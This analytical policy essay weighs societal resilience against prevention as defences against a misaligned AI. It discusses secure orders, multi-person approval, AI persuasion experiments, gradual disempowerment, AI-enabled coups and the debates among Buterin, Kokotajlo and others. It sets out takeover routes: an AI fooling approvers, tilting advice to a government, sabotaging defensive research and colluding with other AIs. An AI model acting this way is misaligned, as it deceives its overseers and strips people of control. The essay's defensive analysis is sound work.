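One-time pads are still hard to distribute. If 50 offices all need to communicate privately with each other, they need 1,225 separate pads, one for each pair. Giving each office a pad shared with one hub takes only 50, but whoever controls the hub can then read and forge every message. Each pad also has to be truly random, and nobody may use it twice. In 1942 a Soviet supplier duplicated some pages, which eventually allowed American codebreakers to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

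An intruder in the computer that reads the card can also copy it or change the message before encryption. The two sides could use separate, cheap devices that never connect to a network, though any flaw built in at the factory would remain. For a short order, encrypting by hand with pencil and paper is slower but safer.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Michael Vermeer, who judged that existing tools were unlikely to stop a rogue AI once it had spread, is more hopeful about safeguards of this kind. In the 2025 RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, he and Chad Heitzenrater propose that fundamental limits could support reliable protection even against a superintelligence. They summarise a thought experiment in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it.

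AIvan starts out able to find stored keys and ends up able to invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding layers of defense. They move their keys offline, so AIvan can't find them by searching a server. They put their equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals that might leak the keys. They adopt post-quantum algorithms in case AIvan can break the older ones. Finally, they use a one-time pad made from true randomness, which leaves no mathematical problem for AIvan to solve.

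Each layer makes AIvan spend more time, computing power or energy and raises the chance that someone notices, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that any layer is perfect. They present their conclusion as a hypothesis for others to test, and so far it is better supported for the pad itself than for the people who hold it. Their scenario is also about keeping messages secret, while officials in an emergency would often worry more about forged orders than overheard ones.

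### Several people to fool

AIvan, the attacker, could persuade Bob to hand over the message instead of attacking the mathematics that protects it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels, or routes around a protocol, but note that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

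If an AI has a 30% chance of fooling each of five approvers, and they judge independently, its chance of fooling all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five follow the advice of the same lawyer or AI assistant, the AI only has to fool that adviser, and its chance may be 30% again. Even if its chance of fooling the adviser is only 10%, its chance of getting all five approvals rises from 0.2% to about 10%. Five signatures are therefore poor evidence that five people judged independently, so the approvers should work for different managers and get their information from different sources.

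Requiring everyone's approval also makes an action easier to block. The table assumes that each of the five approvers is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the AI fools enough people | Chance that enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

An AI that had cut some phone lines would lower the figures in the last column much further. The right number depends on which mistake is worse. Disconnecting a waterworks from the internet is easy to reverse, so one duty manager could be allowed to order it. Reconnecting it, or lifting restrictions on an AI, might need all five.

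The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, and the true probability could be higher. Starting in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had agreed to keep it confined. He reported that he persuaded them to release it in three of five games. The games are weak evidence because he kept the transcripts secret and the volunteers all knew that no actual AI would get out, although some stood to lose real money. If each approver gave in with the same probability, 0.6, five independent approvers would all give in about 8% of the time.

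An AI can also try again. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 attempts if nobody reacted to the failures. Approvers who refuse a suspicious request therefore need to tell the others at once, through a channel the AI doesn't control, which probably helps more than requiring a sixth signature.

### Objections to relying on these safeguards

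Critics of the RAND proposal object that people have already beaten safeguards like these. Stuxnet got into a plant whose computers were physically separated from outside networks, and someone who can manipulate a guard doesn't need to break the encryption or the shielding. The critics argue that a superintelligence should find such attacks easier than humans do.

The objection is right about any single safeguard but less convincing against a combination. Stuxnet took years of preparation for one kind of target, and an AI that had to corrupt several people at each of hundreds of sites would run a much greater risk of exposure. But nobody has tested such a combination against anything like a superintelligent AI, so it would be too strong to call the AI's chances of success "vanishingly small".

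Timing is a more serious problem. AI Frontiers cites an official US estimate that engineers have historically taken 10 to 20 years to adopt new encryption algorithms throughout the systems that need them. Reviewers also have to repeat security reviews as AI improves, and AI may improve faster than they can work. RAND partly accepts this objection in *Planning and Preparedness*, which concludes that the tools for a crisis must exist long before it arrives.

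A government can protect its most important orders without replacing the encryption of the whole internet. Suppose 300 people can restart the grid, shut down large data centres or command the armed forces. A few couriers could bring each of them a code list and a pad within a month, and the 300 could practise using them in an afternoon. This would protect only a small number of decisions, not the millions of pumps, vehicles and payment systems that take orders from machines. Committees of people could not guard all of those.

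### What secure orders take from an attacker

Good communication helps people limit the damage from an attack, though it prevents little destruction directly. Crews can bring power to the plant that needs it, and a region with spare respirators can send them to one that has run out. Communication reduces the harm less than stocks and spare parts do, because a working radio can't replace a missing transformer.

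An AI that relies on threats benefits if leaders can't tell what has happened. It could claim to have poisoned ten cities after poisoning one, and back the claim with fake calls from nine mayors. Authenticated reports would expose the bluff within minutes, though they wouldn't weaken a threat the AI could carry out. Authentication can also stop troops from obeying a fake surrender order. In March 2022, hackers spread a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. The video was clumsy, and Zelensky could quickly answer with his own. A better fake released during a blackout might need to fool only one garrison.

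Unlike most of the measures discussed so far, authenticated communication considerably hinders an AI that uses disorder as cover, because much of the disorder consists of people not knowing which reports and orders to believe. If the staff who monitor an AI can reach the data centre's operators by radio and prove who they are, a blackout or a flood of fake calls gives the AI less time unobserved. The monitoring staff need to be given radios and codes, and they need to test both regularly. The codes are no help if the AI has already persuaded the person entitled to use them.

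## Takeover by persuasion and economic capture

Checking who sent an order is no help if a misaligned AI has persuaded the sender, or if the sender's ministry can no longer function without the AI. This suggests an argument against relying on harm tolerance:

1. Harm tolerance limits physical damage.
2. An AI can gain control through consent, dependence or purchase without causing any physical damage.
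3. Harm tolerance therefore leaves those routes to control open.

The first premise is true of nearly every measure described so far, from grain reserves to spare transformers. But harm tolerance also aims to keep results reversible, and a government that could take its powers back from an AI would meet that standard. Grain reserves do little to help a government do this. The second premise depends on how well AI can persuade people and how much institutions come to rely on it.

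### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people how far they agreed with a statement, had them talk for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their minds, and asked again. Compared with a control group, opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points.

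A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36–42% of the original shift. If the average effect faded at the same rate, between 3.4 and 3.9 points would remain.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a large number of factual claims. Using personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than a point. In the most persuasive settings, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Special training made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so restricting access to the largest models wouldn't keep this ability scarce.

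Comparisons with human persuaders also favour AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as the participant's age and politics, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later fixed a calculation error. The corrected analysis does not establish that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, but GPT-4's advantage over human opponents stands. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models and measured an average effect of 0.203 scale points, against 0.135 for human persuasion.

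AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

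In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot and, after a month, secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

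Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden campaign about 1%, which could be due to chance. The chatbot had an opportunity to raise the argument in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never encountered it. Users still rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

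### From a changed opinion to control of an institution

None of these experiments measured control. A voter whose opinion has moved nine points may move back after hearing other arguments before the next election. To keep control, an AI would need decisions that remain in force after the persuasion fades. A minister who signs a ten-year contract is still bound by it if doubts arise a month later. An AI would therefore gain more from persuading a few officials to do something irreversible than from shifting public opinion.

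The petition results suggest that an AI attempting takeover by persuasion should look for officials who already want to automate their department. But the results are weak evidence that it would succeed, because signing a petition carries almost no risk, while handing over a department can end an official's career.

The hidden campaign failed partly because people rarely talk to chatbots about policy. Officials who use an AI as an adviser talk to it about policy all day, so it would easily find chances to influence them. It could also be much subtler. Suppose it makes 5,000 recommendations a year and tilts 100 of them in its own favour. An auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the tilted ones, and may mistake any that do appear for reasonable judgments.

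Institutions have defences that a lone participant in an experiment lacks. Other departments compete for the same money, people who lose from a decision can go to court, and journalists look for mistakes. Officials can also have their own statisticians check the AI's claims, which matters if up to 30% of those claims are wrong. The evidence makes it plausible that an AI could sway particular decisions by persuasion, but it doesn't show that an AI could control an institution for years by the same means. An AI could control an institution much more easily if the institution couldn't function without it.

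### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how that dependence might develop without any AI planning it. The paper argues that people influence states and economies in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because states and companies need people to do the work, and so can't neglect them completely. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

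In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff lose business to those that don't. Wages then shrink, and people have less influence over what the economy produces.

States have similar reasons to look after their citizens, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend the vote. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can ignore them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

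Resistance also weakens as people do less of a country's work. If they do 60% of it by value and half of them go on strike, output falls by about 30%. If they do 5%, the same strike cuts output by 2.5%, and the government can wait for the strikers to give up.

Trying to fix one part of the system can strain another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a government that depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that let them use more AI.

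Each AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks. A misaligned AI could exploit the result, because fewer people would have the power to stop it. The slow pace is a disadvantage for an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months, but it could still use dependence that built up before it existed.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, when people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and sometimes reverse a trend. He considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict, and expects upheaval to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they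 expect it to do.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, since the strike example suggests that resistance works best early, when daily life is still comfortable and fewer people see a need to resist.

A second objection concerns ownership. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic doubted that an economy could grow enormously without shareholders, taxpayers or at least corrupt politicians getting rich and choosing what to consume, since retired people already live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for a time while their share of economic power shrinks. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need courts and police to protect their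 property, and by then those might answer to AI-run institutions.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that paths to disempowerment without deliberate power-seeking still rely on AI being misaligned, and that they worry him much less than AI that seeks power. He thinks the most convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. If he is right, aligned AI would remove much of the danger, but the attacker considered here is misaligned and would have a strong reason to speed up disempowerment.

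### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to cooperate, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose the plot. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If AI does all but 20 of the jobs, the chance rises to 82%. Real plotters choose loyal people and can survive some refusals, but replacing staff with obedient machines would still remove an important obstacle.

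Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that appears to serve everyone. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A misaligned AI resembles an AI with a secret loyalty, except that it serves its own goals instead of a person's.

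A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected to treating a human coup as an alternative to a takeover by AI. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it during the coup and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could take the power for itself. The commenter also noted that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would be at least some evidence that people can make AI obey. The objection is sound, and it makes *AI-enabled coups* more relevant to misaligned AI.

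The scenario is also further from today's conditions than the persuasion experiments are. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields. Human soldiers and police can also still refuse a government's orders, even if AI has replaced its clerks. Once machines replace them too, a coup might succeed without damaging power stations or other infrastructure.

### A well-stocked country that follows one AI's advice

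A hypothetical country has full granaries, a power grid that can split into sections that run independently, and sealed refuges. Its ministries have followed one AI's advice for six years because the advice has been good. Each ministry saves money by leaving vacancies unfilled, as the AI suggests. The AI also drafts laws and summarises the objections to them. A company it controls buys the firms that maintain the waterworks at a fair price.

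The AI is misaligned, and by the sixth year no minister can carry out a policy it opposes. The table lists what would normally trigger each resilience measure.

| Measure | What sets it in motion | What people see in this country |
|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Deliveries stop | Shops are full |
| Islanding and black start | The grid fails | The lights stay on |
| Isolation of waterworks | Signs of an intruder | The AI has a valid contract and password |
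| Respirators | A disease spreads | Nobody is unusually ill |
| Refuges | A catastrophe begins outside | Life outside is pleasant |
| Code lists for orders | Doubt about who sent an order | The minister really did send it |
| Shutdown measures | Evidence that an AI is out of control | The AI writes the threat assessments |

None of the events in the middle column ever happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. The imaginary country case has a single agent but no defining event, and these measures all start only after such an event.

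The reserves may even help the AI, because if it controls the ministries, it also controls the granaries. A government with five months of fuel can outlast a strike by lorry drivers, and one that can divide its grid can cut off a rebellious region while keeping the capital supplied. Food in people's own homes, by contrast, lets them hold out against the government.

The AI could also advise the country to sell its reserves, and that advice might look reasonable. Sweden, for example, chose to dismantle most of its stockpiles after the Cold War.

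### Keeping a way out

Defenders of harm tolerance can reply that some kinds of resilience preserve people's power to refuse an AI. A waterworks that staff can run by hand doesn't have to renew its contract with the AI, and a minister can reject the AI's budget if officials still know how to write one. The same skills and equipment that help a country withstand a cyberattack would let it dismiss an AI adviser it no longer trusted. Sienicki and Sienicki support this reply when they argue that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

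This is a strong reply because it applies even if nobody foresaw how the AI would gain influence. But a way out is useful only if someone in authority notices the problem, wants to leave and can afford to. The chance of leaving in a given year is

P(notice) × P(want to leave, having noticed) × P(can afford to, wanting to)

Suppose the first two are 50% each. If the chance that the country can afford to leave is 20%, its chance of leaving is 5% a year, or 23% over five years. If resilience raises the last factor to 80%, the chance of leaving rises to 20% a year, or 67% over five years. But if the AI hides its influence and the chance of noticing falls to 5%, the same resilient country has a 2% chance of leaving each year, or 10% over five years.

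Resilience mostly affects the last factor. To notice, people need something to compare the AI's advice with, and a country that has relied on one adviser for six years may have nothing. Even people who notice may not want to stop relying on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, at least for a while. A politician who proposed giving up these benefits because of a suspicion would probably lose the next election.

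Leaving also gets harder over time. If a tenth of the experienced staff retire each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after seven years. A country that leaves on its own may also fall behind rivals that keep using AI, so leaving could be too damaging even if it is technically easy.

Harm tolerance also helps in emergencies, when governments tend to delegate most readily because a system that seems able to restore order is hard to turn down. A country that can restart its own grid has less reason to hand the job to an AI after a blackout. But this helps only against takeovers that begin with a crisis, which the imaginary country never had.

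### Measures aimed at these routes

The most direct measure is to limit what officials may delegate to AI. A government could let AI draft a budget but require people to decide on appointments, large contracts and any change to the rules on AI. Human approval isn't enough if officials sign whatever they are given, so the rule also needs to give them enough time and staff to reach their own view. The most serious decisions could require approval from several people with separate advisers.

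Waiting periods would help because persuasion fades. If more than half of an argument's effect disappears within a month, a minister who has to wait a month before signing an irreversible contract will be less swayed by the argument when deciding. The AI would have to stay out of the discussion during that time, or it could persuade the minister again. Contracts could also expire every two years unless the ministry has first worked for a week without the AI. Like a black-start test of a power grid, that week would show whether the ministry could still function if it ended the contract.

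Getting advice from several sources makes it easier to notice a problem. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers and that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties. In the example with 100 tilted recommendations among 5,000, suppose a second AI disagrees with 80% of the tilted ones and 20% of the rest. Officials would have to review 1,060 cases instead of 5,000, including 80 of the tilted ones, which they would still have to recognise. Two providers may also share blind spots, as AI-written programs do, so at least one adviser should be a group of people who do their own research.

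Outsiders can also look for bias. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. This works for a public chatbot, but an AI that advises a government may handle secret material that outsiders can't see, and a capable AI might recognise the test questions. Publishing the results could make a biased adviser less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. But an AI could also make an honest rival less persuasive by accusing it of bias.

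Governments could also measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether people can still understand new laws. Signs that people are losing influence would give a country a reason to act even without a visible crisis, provided that officials decide beforehand how they will respond and that the AI doesn't compile the statistics.

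For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI systems may own and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human work in important sectors. They admit such limits are mostly stopgaps. Every such rule reduces the benefits of AI, so companies will try to get around it, and countries that adopt it may lose ground to those that don't. They call for international coordination but say nobody yet has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

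Limits on delegation are the better place to begin because they are cheaper and a government can adopt them alone. They would have to be in force before ministries rely on AI to draft their laws, because a misaligned AI would advise against the limits and could probably give a convincing estimate of how much money the limits waste.

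## Whether harm tolerance can replace prevention

Limits on what officials may delegate are a form of prevention. Whether governments also need to restrict or slow down AI itself depends on how much resilience can achieve without such restrictions. The strong claim is that resilience can replace these restrictions, while the weak claim, which almost nobody disputes, is that it is worth adding to them.

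### What the advocates propose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. He set out the idea in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. AI companies have since adopted the term. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) applies it to a programme that gives vetted biodefence developers access to one of the company's models.

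In July 2025, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applied the idea to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks air filters, ultraviolet lamps, rapid tests and genetic sequencing would make such a complete victory unlikely, and that a high chance of even partial failure would deter the AI from attacking. He wants defences that "armor the sheep" more than ones that "hunt down all the wolves". But he writes that "slowing down superintelligent AI is still good", so he holds only the weak claim.

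Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University come closer to the view that harm tolerance can replace prevention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they urge governments to "reject nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a defence that relies on a few companies guarding their models fails if one model leaks. In a 2026 follow-up for the institute, they say that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so governments should hurry to protect the schools, hospitals and power grids that attackers will be able to reach.

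Their argument is mainly about people who misuse AI. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and concede that nonproliferation "might help to contain a superintelligence". They also admit that some of their proposals, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, though they would still pursue these cautiously. They use "resilience" broadly, to include bug bounties, better patching and screening of DNA orders. These all count as prevention in this report, so much of their plan replaces one kind of prevention with another.

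Other critics think hardening society will fail unless governments also keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Defenders would need a defence against every cheap weapon a superintelligent AI could design, and nobody can recall a model after its release. They still favour investing in defences, because better defences raise the level of capability at which restrictions become necessary.

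Against a misaligned AI, harm tolerance can replace prevention only if people can build the defences in time, the defences cover every route the AI might take, the AI systems that defenders rely on are trustworthy, and people can bear the losses.

### Whether the defences would arrive in time

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, that quick testing and quarantine could cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to people's immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop even measles. The fourfold figure has some support from a 1942 report by William Wells and colleagues, in which about 13% of susceptible pupils caught measles in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, against about 54% in classrooms without them. But later school trials mostly failed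 to replicate this result, and the Australian care homes had only about 9% fewer infections, a factor of 1.1. With 1.1 in place of 4, the total reduction is about fivefold. That would lower a reproduction number of 15 to about 3, so the disease would still spread. Lamps in every room should reduce transmission more, but they would have to be installed first.

Buterin answers that AI will speed up the work. If the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors and lamps in our buildings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied on LessWrong that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson thought six months would matter little, because taking over and installing physical defences would both take years. Davidson is probably right about an AI that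 first has to build an army of robots, but an AI that attacks with a pathogen or over a network might not need years.

Kokotajlo agreed that defenders would have more time if AI progressed more slowly, which is an argument for combining the two strategies. Suppose attackers will gain some capability in 12 months and the defence against it takes 36 months to install, leaving people exposed for 24 months. Delaying the capability by six months cuts the exposure to 18 months, a crash programme that installs the defence a year sooner cuts it to 12, and doing both cuts it to six.

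The kind of delay needed depends on the attacker. Keeping a model away from criminals does not stop a misaligned AI that is already running on its developer's computers. To address that threat, governments would have to slow the training of such models or require tests before developers use them internally. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, that capabilities leak within months, is much weaker against these measures because a model can't leak before it has been trained.

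Software could eventually favour defenders. Buterin expects developers to run the best bug-finding AI on their own code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find in the most critical programs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws, and that defenders have gained the most from them. But repairs still lag far behind discoveries, especially in places like water plants.

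Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will prepare at all. In the LessWrong discussion, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. That is only one example, but his point is supported by how few reusable respirators have been bought since the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What is being spent

The largest pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the money is for curing diseases and AI resilience, but did not say how much each would get. Under resilience, he listed biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children. Only part of the biosecurity work would be harm tolerance.

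Actual payments are much smaller. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times, adds that it approved $1 billion in commitments over the most recent eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. Some of this is clearly for purposes other than resilience. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. If both count towards the $1 billion, at most about $825 million remains for resilience, Alzheimer's research and everything else. Spending all of that on reusable respirators at $20 each would buy about 41 million, fewer than the 50 million American workers who might need one.

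The OpenAI Foundation could afford far more. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). But a fund that consists mostly of shares in one AI developer might lose much of its value after a disaster caused by AI, just when people needed the money.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help to cyberdefence for essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory and that the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to models, not cash. Most of this pays for prevention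 or for more use of AI, and AI credits can't buy physical equipment such as spare electrical transformers.

### Whether they cover every route

An attacker needs only one route that works. If defenders close ten routes and each defence independently has a 95% chance of holding, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither could produce a sudden, clean victory.

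He also names three conditions for success: Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or dominate information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. These conditions rule out much of what a takeover would involve. Meeting them depends largely on prevention, so harm tolerance can't replace it.

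Kokotajlo accepts that such defences might stop the AI from winning in a single blow, but he does not accept that they would stop it from winning a war. He wrote that France might have a power grid no superintelligence can hack and still face an army of robots built in the United States and China. He also thinks some threats are better dealt with at the source, as when the police look for murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For superintelligence, he argues that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not.

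Defenders can reduce the risk without making every defence perfect. But to do without prevention, they would need good defences against persuasion, economic capture and weapons not yet invented, and the measures in this field fall far short of that.

### If the defenders' AI is misaligned too

Abram Demski, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, made a more basic objection. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs are misaligned and work together, and people rely on them to develop new defences. If a defence could block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data, so defensive research could fail at all of them for the same reason.

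Davidson thought people might catch the sabotage. An AI company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that an omission rarely proves anything. He wrote that if outside experts listed ten ways for OpenAI to keep its own power in check, probably none would already be under way, yet few people would conclude that the company was evil.

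Suppose an honest AI leaves out 15 of the experts' 50 ideas because it judges them differently. A misaligned AI leaves out the same 15, plus the three that would stop it. Eighteen omissions don't look very different from 15, so Kokotajlo is right that comparing the AI's list with the experts' may not reveal that the AI is misaligned. The comparison is still useful, because people can build the three missing defences themselves.

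Competing AIs might also restrain one another. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson, expected misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people and inform on the others, since people can make credible promises through courts and contracts. Finnveden doubted that people would offer it enough. It seems unsafe to assume either outcome, but the possibility that one AI would inform on the others is a reason not to concentrate all AI development in one project.

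Demski's objection is strongest against defences that nobody can develop or run without advanced AI. Many older defences need no trusted AI once built.

| Defence | Does it need AI to work? | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Air filter | No | Measure the particles on both sides |
| Hand-operated valve | No | Turn it |
| Outbreak detection by sequencing | It needs software | Repeat the test in a second laboratory |
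| Immune treatment redesigned for each new pathogen | Probably | Clinical trials, which take time |
| Personal AI that warns of manipulation | Yes | Compare it with other AIs, which may be misaligned too |

A misaligned AI can't tamper with the manufacture of a filter made last year, and it can't open a valve by persuasion. Such defences are also available now, before anyone has built an AI that would try to sabotage them. They are therefore a better first purchase than the wearable devices Buterin imagines, which would print and inject a treatment for any infection.

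Passive defences have limits. Filters clog and valves rust, so people need to keep making parts without the AI's help. An AI that advises a government could recommend scrapping the defences as obsolete. They also don't protect officials from an adviser who lies. Buterin wants officials to have a slightly less capable AI on their side against a superhuman persuader, but Kokotajlo doubts that a trustworthy one would exist. If Kokotajlo is right, passive defences would still make a violent takeover harder, but preventing a takeover by persuasion would require ensuring that the leading AI is aligned or not building it.

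### Who bears the accepted harm

Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. They argue that restrictions burden companies for harm that malicious users cause. This objection is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't apply to a misaligned AI, because no malicious user is involved and the developer built the system that attacks. If society relies on resilience alone, the developer keeps the profits while taxpayers and utilities pay for the reserves and the people whom the reserves fail to protect suffer the harm.

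Harm that is small on average can fall mostly on a few people. Suppose a government decides that its country of 300 million people can survive a two-day blackout that kills 3,000 of them. The average risk of death is one in 100,000. But if all the deaths are among 300,000 people who depend on medical equipment at home, their risk is one in 100. Giving each of them a $1,000 battery would cost $300 million. If the government calls the blackout tolerable without buying the batteries, it has decided that those people should bear nearly all of the risk.

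Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the same principle can also support restrictions. Someone on a ventilator could reasonably reject a policy that exposes them to attacks so that companies can release AI sooner, particularly if the policy depends on the controversial belief that the attacks will be survivable. A levy on AI developers, like the energy levy that pays for Finland's reserves, would make the arrangement fairer, but it couldn't compensate people killed in the attacks.

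Accepting losses also makes sense only when people can recover from them. A town can tolerate an occasional water outage because the water comes back. A 1% yearly chance of a permanent takeover adds up to about a 40% chance over 50 years, and people could not recover from a takeover and apply what they had learned.

Resilience is politically difficult even when the losses are smaller, because it requires legislatures, agencies and local operators to cooperate for years, whereas a restriction may take one executive order. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains why governments have neglected resilience, and they warn that continued neglect will force governments into harsher and less effective measures. A government might also reject restrictions, as they advise, but never pay for the defences they recommend.

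### Whether safety encourages risk

People who feel better protected may take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. If AI developers believe that society can absorb an attack, they may test their models less or release them sooner.

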